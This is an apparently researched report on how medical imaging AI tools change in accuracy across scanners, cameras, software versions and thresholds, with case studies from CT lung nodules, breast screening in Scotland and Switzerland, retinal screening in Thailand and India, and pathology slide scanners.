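Suppose a nodule 3 mm deep has a CT value of 0 and the lung around it has a value of −850. With 1 mm slices, at least two slices lie entirely inside the nodule and show it at full contrast. A 5 mm slice that contains the whole nodule also contains 2 mm of lung, so its value is

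(3 × 0 + 2 × (−850)) / 5 = −340.

When a 3 mm nodule lies within a single 5 mm CT slice, its contrast with the lung falls from 850 to 510 Hounsfield units (HU). If the nodule straddles two slices, with 1.5 mm in each, both show a value of −595 HU and the contrast falls to 255 HU, 30% of the original. Radiologists call this the partial volume effect. Thick slices also remove a useful clue to shape. A blood vessel seen end-on looks like a round nodule in one slice, but can be distinguished from one because it continues through the next few.

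In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) measured how simulated changes in scan settings affected a freely available nodule detector. The test used 21 scans containing 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. Soliman blurred the scans along the length of the body to imitate thicker slices and added random noise to imitate a lower X-ray dose.

| Version of the scans | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
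|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 of 126 | 45.2% |
| 50% dose | 53 of 126 | 42.1% |
| 25% dose | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 of 126 | 26.2% |

A network can average out much of the random noise over neighbouring voxels, but a thicker slice changes the nodule's brightness. The gap between the 5 mm images and the other images persisted at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so resetting the threshold would not have closed it. Thick slices share this problem with device B in the previous section.

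The low starting point is a serious problem for the study, though. Soliman attributes it to using the detector outside its training data, but the detector was trained on LUNA16, a benchmark drawn from the same public collection as the 21 test scans, so the scans should have been fairly similar to its training data. The detection part of AVIEW LCS was also trained on LUNA16 and still found over 80% of the important nodules in Tianjin. The 21 scans averaged 6 nodules each, compared with 1.3 in LUNA16 (1,186 nodules in 888 scans). The patients may have been unusual, or some nodules may have been counted more than once. Even before any blurring, the detector found nothing in one scan with 10 nodules.

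With only 21 patients, a few scans can change the totals considerably. The simulation is probably more realistic for slice thickness than for dose, because a real thick slice is close to an average of thin ones, while the texture of real low-dose noise depends on the scanner and kernel. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the doses were cut to 25% and 50% or by those amounts. The direction and mechanism are believable, but the 26.2% figure should not serve as an estimate for other tools.

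Commercial products can do much better on real thick slices. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026), two products found 80.2% and 89.2% of 353 nodules and masses on 5 mm scans of 102 patients. They raised between 5 and 8 false alarms per scan, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 for the two radiologists. The study does not measure how much thick slices reduce performance, because it had no thin-slice versions of the same scans and included large masses, which 5 mm slices do not hide.

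### A software upgrade in Scotland

In breast screening, a routine upgrade to X-ray machines roughly tripled the number of women a commercial AI tool would have called back. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, 2023) found this while testing whether the tool would work in the Grampian region of Scotland. They ran it on the stored mammograms (breast X-rays) of 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019, and it played no part in the women's care.

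The tool, Kheiron Medical Technologies' Mia, gives each woman a score between 0 and 1. Kheiron had trained and tested it on images from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines. Grampian's five machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had set up Mia for an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Dimensions.

Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at its preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service recalled. In the 45,444 screens that the team later kept for testing, Mia's recall rate would have been 48.3%.

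The researchers then gave Kheiron a sample of local screens, including 200 women with confirmed cancer, so it could choose a threshold for Grampian. (Vendors call this calibrating the threshold, which is different from both kinds of calibration described earlier.) Kheiron proposed 0.2938. When the team applied this threshold month by month, the recall rate jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date.

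The cause was a software upgrade. Information stored with the images showed that each jump matched the date the machine's software went from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia would have recalled 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and 23.8% to 38.6% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the fifth machine did not receive the upgrade during the study. A change in the local population is a poor explanation, because it would have affected all the machines together, and the four upgrades happened at different times.

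The human readers' performance changed little. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher after the upgrade. The new software included several enhancements that could alter the images, and the study does not establish which of them affected Mia.

Kheiron set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. Too few women with cancer had been screened on the upgraded machines to set the second threshold reliably, so the team had to supply 35 more cancer cases.

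| 45,444 test screens | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 cancers that it caught with the preset threshold. The recall rate of 13.0% is still above the UK's limit of 9%, though that limit applies to the combined decision of two readers. Sensitivity here covers only the cancers that the service found at screening. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

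The study covers one product in one region, but it included nearly all eligible women in the order they attended, and the staggered upgrades make the cause of the change in performance unusually clear. Only 0.8% of the women had cancer found at screening, so a clinic would have to screen about 25,000 women to collect 200 cases for setting a new threshold.

### One AI tool, three makers of mammography machine

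Because of the cost, England's breast screening programme does not routinely store mammograms in their original form, before the manufacturer's software processes them (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*). A clinic that keeps only processed images cannot check how last year's mammograms would have looked under this year's software.

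*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial tool ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The sites used machines from Siemens, GE and Philips. The tool scores each examination up to 100. The team first chose the single threshold that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity overall, then chose a separate one for each machine.

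| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| **Same threshold for all (23)** | | | |
| Women flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the same threshold for every machine, the tool missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines, but only 2 of 62 on the Siemens machines and 2 of 20 on the GE machines. The Philips scores remained about 10 points lower on average after the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery. Neither the screening programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference, although the tool's licence covered all three makes. A radiologist who reads images from several machines could easily find a score of 20 reassuring,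 even though it is unusually high for a Philips image.

With separate thresholds, the tool flagged almost a third fewer women and caught two more cancers overall. Its sensitivity on Philips mammograms still fell short of the 94.3% that radiologists had achieved on the same machines. An executive at iCAD, which makes the tool, told the researchers that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That would explain the weak Philips results, but differences in image quality or positioning might too. Only 35 women with cancer had a Philips mammogram, so the 95% confidence interval for the tool's 77.1% sensitivity on those mammograms runs from 60% to 90%. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which tends to make results look better than they are.

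*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on images from three Swedish regions. All three separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips machines are not a problem for AI in general. The study then set each system's threshold on one maker's images and applied it to the other's.

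| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips | GE | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

The ranges cover the three systems. An increase of 442% means that more than five times as many healthy women are flagged. With the opposite mistake, the tool would miss up to a third of the cancers it should have found, and staff are less likely to notice.

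Scores on Philips images were high in Sweden and low in Switzerland, so a clinic can't use a correction worked out for another product. The same images also affected the three Swedish systems very differently. One system had the smallest change in every column of the table, while the other two both had changes above 430% in false positives on Philips images. The machines were in different regions, but the women in those regions had similar ages, breast density and cancer rates. Of the six kinds of mismatch that Schurz and colleagues tested, including age and breast density, the maker of the machine had by far the largest effect. Even the two regions that both used GE machines got significantly different results, possibly because their software versions differed.

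### Why some results hold up

The most reassuring recent evidence comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The system performed about equally well on machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens, and it found more cancers than the first human reader at every service.

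But the team had set a separate threshold for each service, using older images from that service. At three of the five services, every image came from a single maker's machines, so the service's threshold was also a threshold for that maker. This probably explains part of the consistency, but not all of it, because one service used the same threshold for GE machines, which produced a third of its images, and Hologic machines, which produced the rest.

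The results were less consistent between two models from the same maker. The system would have recalled 10.9% of women on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on the older Lorad Selenia. The same two models were involved in Scotland, where a different company's tool also recalled too many women on the newer one. Listing the makers in a tool's test data is therefore not enough to show that the tool will work on a particular machine.

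*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) evaluated Mia on 275,900 mammograms from four makers' machines. The preset threshold that failed in Scotland came from an early report of this work. Sharma and colleagues' example images range from Hologic's, which emphasise sharp features the most, to Siemens's, which emphasise soft ones. The evaluation covered a lot of variation, but it did not include the Grampian machines.

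*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviewed twelve studies of commercial tools, and all but one used either the vendor's default threshold or one chosen in advance on other data. Fixing the threshold this way makes the test fair, but the resulting recall rates apply to the machines and software in each study.

A tool can also look stable because the people using it correct its errors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany, at 12 sites with machines from five makers. Radiologists read 260,739 of the women's mammograms with an AI-supported viewer, and the recall rate across the whole study was 4.2%. Because radiologists made the decisions, recalls might not have risen even if one machine raised the AI's scores. An overall rate can also hide a problem at one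 site.

Some models seem less sensitive to the machine than others. MamaDino, a research model that predicts a woman's three-year risk of breast cancer, held up well across Hologic and GE machines, though the data included too few Siemens images to judge those (*MamaDino*, 2026). Pretraining on more mammograms does not reliably make a model less sensitive. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that the two best models on unfamiliar data had both learned from mammograms paired with text, but their performance still varied between datasets. DINOv3, which learned from images alone, remained competitive with them.

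*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) compares its own results with other tests of the same program, which looks for unexpected blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. In three of those tests, specificity stayed between 99.6% and 99.8%, but sensitivity ranged from 82.5% to 95.5%. The hospitals' patients also differed, so the spread does not measure the scanner's effect.

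Thresholds set on local images can also go out of date. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system alongside normal screening at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, they started with thresholds based on images from around 2016. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the older data. But in the first two weeks the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively, for the first human readers.

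Likely reasons included new machines, such as the Selenia Dimensions, and changes in the patients and in how strictly the radiologists read. The team raised the thresholds, and the system's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. The first readers recalled 4.7% at both services over the same period, so the second service's threshold was still too low to meet the team's target of a recall rate within two percentage points of the human rate.

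## What happens to AI eye screening with cheap cameras in ordinary clinics?

Eye-screening software often rejects a photograph without scoring it, whereas a mammography tool scores nearly every image, so a change of machine shows up in its scores. Rejection protects patients from results based on bad pictures, but someone still has to examine those patients. Software that accepts too many bad pictures can report a healthy eye when the picture shows very little.

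### A fifth of the pictures rejected in Thailand

The best-known study is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), for which Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were trying out Google's software for diabetic retinopathy. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software could in principle answer within ten minutes and had been over 90% accurate in earlier tests, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

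Google's software rejected more than a fifth of the images taken in the clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a certain quality, to keep its answers accurate. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They also had to upload every image to remote servers over the clinic's internet connection. At one clinic where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., a nurse said that staff could screen only ten people in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that connection faults sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments.

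Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking pictures or editing them to get them accepted. Editing is riskier than retaking because an edited picture can be accepted even though the detail is still missing.

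The extra visits could also overwhelm the specialists. If Thailand met its target and the software turned away a fifth of patients, 540,000 people a year would need a specialist's examination, or 2,700 for each of the 200 specialists. (The published rejection rate counts images, so the share of patients could be higher or lower.)

During the study, Google stopped automatically referring every patient with an ungradable picture and had eye specialists review the picture and the patient's medical records first, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it used the specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save.

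Researchers also studied the software's accuracy while the fieldwork was under way. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same pictures. Specificity was about 95% for both.

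These results are strong, but they provide little information about the burden of rejected pictures. The trial referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines retinopathy, swelling of the macula (macular oedema), ungradable pictures and poor eyesight. It also excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), a review of the field, puts the share of rejected images in the trial at 8% to 39%. If that range describes differences between clinics, some could use the software almost normally while others lost more than a third of their pictures.

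In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) noted that problems with operators, cameras and slow internet still had no validated solutions. They also considered several benefits unproven, including better referral attendance among patients who get an immediate result.

### Accurate on the pictures it accepts

Google's software, named ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), later went into routine use in southern India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. To check its performance, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, randomly sampled its pictures about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. The final sample had one picture from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, and three US eye doctors graded each picture. The research team included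 staff from Google and from Verily, Google's partner in the programme.

For the two most advanced stages of retinopathy, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It understaged four advanced cases but still graded them "moderate", which was enough for a referral, so the programme referred all 146 patients with advanced disease. That is reassuring, but 146 patients are too few to rule out occasional misses. If the true miss rate were 2%, a sample of this size would still contain no misses about one time in twenty.

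The 97.0% covers only pictures that were good enough to grade. ARDA rejected 947 pictures (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while the doctors rejected 596 (13.1%), so the doctors must have graded at least 351 of the pictures that ARDA rejected. Brant and colleagues explain that ARDA's quality threshold was deliberately strict to give its diagnostic model better pictures, and that individual clinics could in principle loosen it.

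Rejections also affect the reported sensitivity. With four misses, a sensitivity of 97.0% implies that ARDA graded about 133 of the 146 advanced cases and rejected the other 13 or so. Counting those rejections as missed cases would lower sensitivity to about 88%. The programme protected these patients by referring anyone with an ungradable eye. A clinic that sent them home until their next yearly check would miss their advanced disease.

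This protection has a drawback, because poor picture quality led to a large share of the referrals. ARDA rejected more pictures (947) than it graded as moderate retinopathy or worse (674). It rejected 32.5% of pictures from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients, probably because of cataracts and other clouding in the eye, and pupils that do not widen enough. Staff first tried to photograph each eye without drops, up to three times, and used drops only if every attempt failed.

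The true rejection rate could also differ from 20.9% because Brant and colleagues kept only pictures on which all three doctors reached a consensus, which probably removed some borderline pictures. The sites used three camera models, from Topcon, CrystalVue and Forus Health, but the paper's main results combine all three, so those results cannot show whether one camera caused more rejections than another.

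### Accepting almost everything in Punjab

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested several companies' software on images from one low-cost portable camera, the 3nethra Classic from Forus Health. They photographed both eyes of 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh, in northern India, without using pupil-widening drops. Patients at the rural clinic first sat in a dark room for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen.

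The team invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose product had US approval, left the study after early results showed low specificity. Specificity for the remaining three products ranged from 14% to 96%. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% according to the paper's summary, but from 59.7% to 97.7% according to its main text. The main-text range fits the published counts better.

The product with a sensitivity of 97.7% found 130 of the 133 eyes with retinopathy, but it flagged 446 of all 500 eyes and cleared only 50 of the 351 healthy ones. A clinic could get almost the same result by referring everyone. Duggal and colleagues chose a different product, AI-3, for the next stage. It cleared 337 of the 351 healthy eyes but found only 91 of the 133 with retinopathy (68.4%). Part of the difference between the products may come from their decision thresholds.

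AI-3's 68.4% is not directly comparable with ARDA's 97.0% because ARDA's figure covers advanced disease, which is much easier to see. The Punjab team counted eyes with any retinopathy, including the earliest stage, when the only sign may be a few microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels).

AI-3's maker then trained it to grade the stages of retinopathy and to recognise macular oedema. In 2022 an optometrist used it with the same type of camera at a community health centre in Punjab's Moga district to screen 686 eyes of 343 patients. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. AI-3 rejected only 4 of the 50 and gave a result for the rest, including all 21 with cataracts. If it flagged one of those 21 eyes, the patient might still get the right care, but a "healthy" result would be unsafe.

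The paper nevertheless reports good agreement between AI-3 and the graders on picture quality, with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. If AI-3 rejected 4 of the 50 ungradable eyes and none of the others, kappa would be only about 0.14.

A more serious problem is that the sensitivity reported for retinopathy is impossible. Duggal and colleagues report that AI-3's sensitivity rose from 68.4% to 99.6% after the extra training, while its specificity fell from 96.0% to 64.7%. They credit the training for the rise and suggest that cataracts caused the fall. But the graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes, and AI-3 flagged only 124. Even if every flagged eye had retinopathy, its sensitivity would be only 66%.

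The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels, so the calculation treated "no retinopathy" as the finding. The following counts reproduce all four rates the paper reports.

| | Retinopathy | No retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-3 flagged the eye | 119 | 2 |
| AI-3 did not flag the eye | 65 | 450 |
| Total | 184 | 452 |

On these counts, sensitivity is 119/184 = 64.7% and specificity is 450/452 = 99.6%, but the paper swaps the two labels. Of the flagged eyes, 119/121 = 98.3% had retinopathy, and of the unflagged eyes, 450/515 = 87.4% did not. The paper swaps these two rates as well. The counts are a reconstruction, and their total of 184 diseased eyes is slightly below the published 189. But any counts consistent with 124 flagged eyes give a sensitivity of at most 66%.

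AI-3 therefore found about 65% of eyes with retinopathy at the health centre, close to its 68.4% before the extra training. There was no large improvement after the training, and no fall in specificity that cataracts would have to explain. The results for disease that needed referral do not have this labelling problem. AI-3 found 86 of the 109 eyes that needed referral (78.9%), but only 9 of the 34 eyes with macular oedema (26.5%).

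The team managed to contact 28 of the 64 patients whom the health centre had referred, and only 9 of those had gone to see a specialist. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. ARDA's rule of referring every patient with an ungradable picture protects only those who go, and Brant and colleagues measured how many patients were referred but not how many went.

### Products also differ on good cameras

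The Punjab study had no second camera for comparison, so it can't show how much of the weak performance came from the 3nethra. Evidence from England suggests that the choice of software matters a great deal even when the pictures are good. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial products on images from 201,438 visits to the screening service in North East London, where staff used approved cameras and followed England's usual routine, including the pupil drops.

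Human graders classed about 5,622 of these visits (2.8%) as ungradable. The paper does not list how many ungradable visits each product flagged, so the last column of the table is calculated from each product's reported detection rates with and without them.

| Product | Visits with referable disease flagged | Visits without it flagged | Ungradable visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 84% |
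| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 96% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 77% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 56% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 36% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 56% |

Rudnicka and colleagues studied whether software could remove low-risk visits from the queue for human grading. A product could flag a visit because it detected signs of retinopathy, classed the pictures as unusable or failed to process them. MONA raised the fewest false alarms, but it cleared about 3,600 of the 5,622 visits that people had found ungradable. Those visits would have left the queue without anyone looking at the pictures. EyeArt would have caught nearly all of the ungradable visits, but it flagged about three times as many visits without referable disease as MONA did.

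All eight products did much better on advanced disease, finding between 95.8% and 99.5% of visits with proliferative retinopathy, the most severe stage. Most of the variation in their overall sensitivity came from mild retinopathy that had begun to affect the macula. The same product can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which disease stage is measured, as when ARDA's results are compared with AI-3's.

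Another comparison, described in Retinal Physician, tested seven unnamed products on 311,604 pictures from US veterans. Their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, so the variation in Punjab shouldn't be attributed entirely to the low-cost camera.

Older patients' eyes were also harder to screen in England, despite the better equipment. Among patients aged 30 to 44, the human graders who first looked at the pictures recognised 97.7% of active proliferative cases as needing referral, compared with 91.7% among those aged 75 and over. EyeArt wrongly flagged 32.4% of visits without referable disease in the younger group and 56.2% in the older group. Cataracts become more common with age and make pictures from any camera harder for both people and software to read.

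### The room and the person behind the camera

Some of the difference between cheap and expensive screening comes from who takes the photographs and where. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported on a US comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care clinics were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The two kinds of clinic also saw different amounts of disease, so training may not explain the whole gap.

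Pupil-dilating drops would help, but they are often impractical outside a clinic. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) describes high failure rates when screeners use handheld cameras in the community without drops. Clinics that cannot use drops can still darken the room. Duggal and colleagues found that 26% of their early images were ungradable because of uncontrolled lighting and power problems. The figure fell to 4.4% after they set up dark rooms, adjusted the seating and strengthened the equipment. Because they made these changes together, the contribution of each is unclear, but none of them changed the camera or the software.

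Camera makers are trying to build more of this help into the device. *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* (Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Verily camera with software meant to help primary care staff take good pictures without eye drops. Everyone on the team worked at Verily.

Software rules can increase the number of patients who get no result because of bad pictures. In a small study in Oslo, EyeArt could not analyse one eye alone, so a patient with a single ungradable eye got no result for either (*Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, 2025). If each eye had a 10% chance of being ungradable, independently of the other, 19% of patients would get no result, although only 1% would have two ungradable eyes. The Oslo team got around the rule by uploading the good eye's pictures for both eyes.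 This produced a result for the good eye, but in routine care it would also put a false record of the other eye into the system unless staff corrected it.

### From a Canon camera to a Nikon

To measure the camera's effect, researchers have to keep the software the same and change the camera. Tang (2026) did this in *From Canon to Nikon*, using a Brazilian collection of pictures from 8,524 patients at three outpatient centres. About 65% of the pictures came from a Canon CR-2 and the rest from a Nikon NF5050. Both are desktop cameras, but refurbished units are listed online for about 95,000 reais for the Canon and about 35,000 for the Nikon.

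Tang left RETFound-Green, a foundation model pretrained on 75,000 retinal photographs, unchanged and trained simple classifiers on top of it for 12 tasks. Tang trained them using only Canon pictures, then tested them on new Canon pictures and on the Nikon ones. For each task, Tang tried five types of classifier and four image sizes, and picked the combination that did best on Canon pictures set aside for this purpose. The table shows the AUROC for five of the tasks.

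| Task | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Retinal damage from high blood pressure | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |

Performance for diabetic retinopathy did not fall, so a developer who tested only this task would conclude that the model worked equally well on both cameras. But the same model was close to useless for detecting haemorrhage on the Nikon. The difference may be because retinopathy produces several kinds of lesion, so a classifier can make up for one that it recognises poorly, but Tang did not test this.

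The result for haemorrhage is uncertain, though. Its 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap slightly (0.670 to 0.891 for the Canon and 0.451 to 0.716 for the Nikon). The loss was also much smaller with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It was never more than 0.06, and with the largest images the random forest did slightly better on the Nikon. The evidence is firmer for damage from high blood pressure, where performance fell with all 20 combinations of classifier and image size.

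The choice of classifier mattered even more for grading the stage of diabetic retinopathy. Tang scored the grading with a form of kappa that penalises large errors in the stage more than small ones. With images 392 pixels wide, gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, fell from 0.692 on the Canon to 0.527 on the Nikon. A support vector machine, which separates the stages by drawing boundaries between them, rose from 0.635 to 0.705. Tang selected gradient boosting by a rule that used only Canon pictures, but it did clearly worse than the support vector machine on the Nikon. Sharma and Tapadiva's ranking of blood-cell models was a similarly poor guide to results on another source.

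A stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee stable results in a clinic, as with the darker camera in the first section. Tang did not report sensitivity or specificity at a fixed threshold, so the retinopathy classifier could still refer too many or too few patients photographed with a Nikon camera.

The study also cannot fully separate the effect of the camera from the effect of picture quality. Specialists rated 18.6% of the Nikon pictures inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the field of view, which was inadequate in 15.8% of Nikon pictures and 4.8% of Canon ones. The Nikon pictures were no more likely to be out of focus or badly lit. The field-of-view problems could reflect the camera's design, how operators aimed it, or how well patients kept still. The patients photographed with each camera may also have differed, which could change the scores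 without any fault in the device.

Other studies disagree on how much the camera matters. Tang cites earlier work by Han and colleagues in which performance at detecting referable retinopathy ranged from 0.818 to 0.978 depending on the camera model. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports uniform performance across several cameras, though the researchers were evaluating their own system on existing pictures. Photographing the same eyes with each camera on the same day would remove the differences between patients and leave only those that come from the camera and its operator. Sarao and colleagues did this with two kinds of light source.

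## How do slide scanners and stains affect AI that reads tissue?

Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. Pathology allows a cleaner test of the device than any other field in this report, because a laboratory can scan the same slide on five different scanners. The tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same, so any difference between the images comes from the scanning.

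### From tissue to file

Technicians soak the tissue in formalin to preserve it, set it in wax and cut it into sections a few micrometres thick. The sections are almost colourless, so technicians stain them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a piece of tissue 15 mm square produces an image of 3.6 billion pixels. The scanner's software adjusts the colours and compresses the image.

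*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) lists differences between laboratories in preservation, section thickness, staining method and stain batch. Scanners also differ in colour response, resolution, compression and image processing. Thickness alone has a visible effect. If a section 4 micrometres thick lets through half the light of some colour, a 5-micrometre section of the same tissue, equally stained throughout, lets through 0.5^(5/4), or about 42%.

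Some breast cancers overproduce a protein called HER2, and a brown stain shows how much of it a tumour has. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* describes images of stained tissue from three hospitals with three scanner models. One scanner gave warm colours but tended to saturate where the stain was strong, another gave colder colours and a weaker brown, and the third had a noisier background. Pathologists can generally read slides despite such differences. For software, saturation is the most worrying of them because it destroys detail.

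Each scanner manufacturer also has its own file format and compression. According to *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, many researchers then save pieces of the image as JPEGs, which can discard more detail. A laboratory can calibrate a scanner's colours with a reference slide, the approach that *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* evaluates, but this doesn't correct for differences in how thickly the tissue was cut.

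A slide image has billions of pixels, too many for a model to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. Thiringer and colleagues used tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, each covering tissue about 0.11 mm across. A foundation model turns each tile into a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, called features. A smaller model, trained to answer one question, then weights the tiles and combines them into a score for the whole slide.

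### The same slides on five scanners

Scanner differences are easy to miss without images of the same tissue from different scanners. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out the same 480 regions from every scan. The regions' colours and features overlapped heavily between scanners, because tissue varies so much from region to region. The features separated clearly by scanner once the team plotted how much each region's image differed from the image of the same region on a reference scanner.

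The team, all from the AI company Lunit, also trained a model on images from two of the five scanners to outline cancer and the tissue around it. When the model outlined the same region in images from two different scanners, the two outlines had an average Dice score of about 0.85. For the worst pair of scanners, the score was about 0.76.

Thiringer and colleagues tested foundation models on 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital, each scanned on five machines from three manufacturers. They compared 13 pathology models and an older network trained on ordinary photographs. They trained small models on top of each one to predict the tumour's grade and whether it had HER2 or either of two hormone receptors. The training slides came from a separate US collection that more than 40 sites contributed to.

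The AUROC was broadly similar across the five scanners, although most models did consistently worse on grade with the one that scans at lower magnification. The answers for individual patients were less stable. The team treated each scanner as a separate grader and found that agreement between them, measured by kappa, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the foundation model and the question.

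The lowest value was for HER2, which 8.8% of the patients had. If a model flagged that share of patients on every scanner, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that only about 45% of the patients it flagged on one scanner were also flagged on another.

Model calibration also varied with the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues found systematic differences in the predicted probabilities between most pairs of scanners. The five sets of images show the same patients, so the true share with high-grade tumours is the same in each set. A model whose average probability differs between two scanners can therefore match that share on at most one of them. The study compared the probabilities with each other and not with the patients' diagnoses, so it doesn't show which scanner's probabilities are closer to the truth.

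Two of the five scanners were units of the same Hamamatsu model, and their images produced nearly identical results. One foundation model, Virchow, could still distinguish slightly between the two units, much as Bender and colleagues' network could between units of a photoacoustic scanner.

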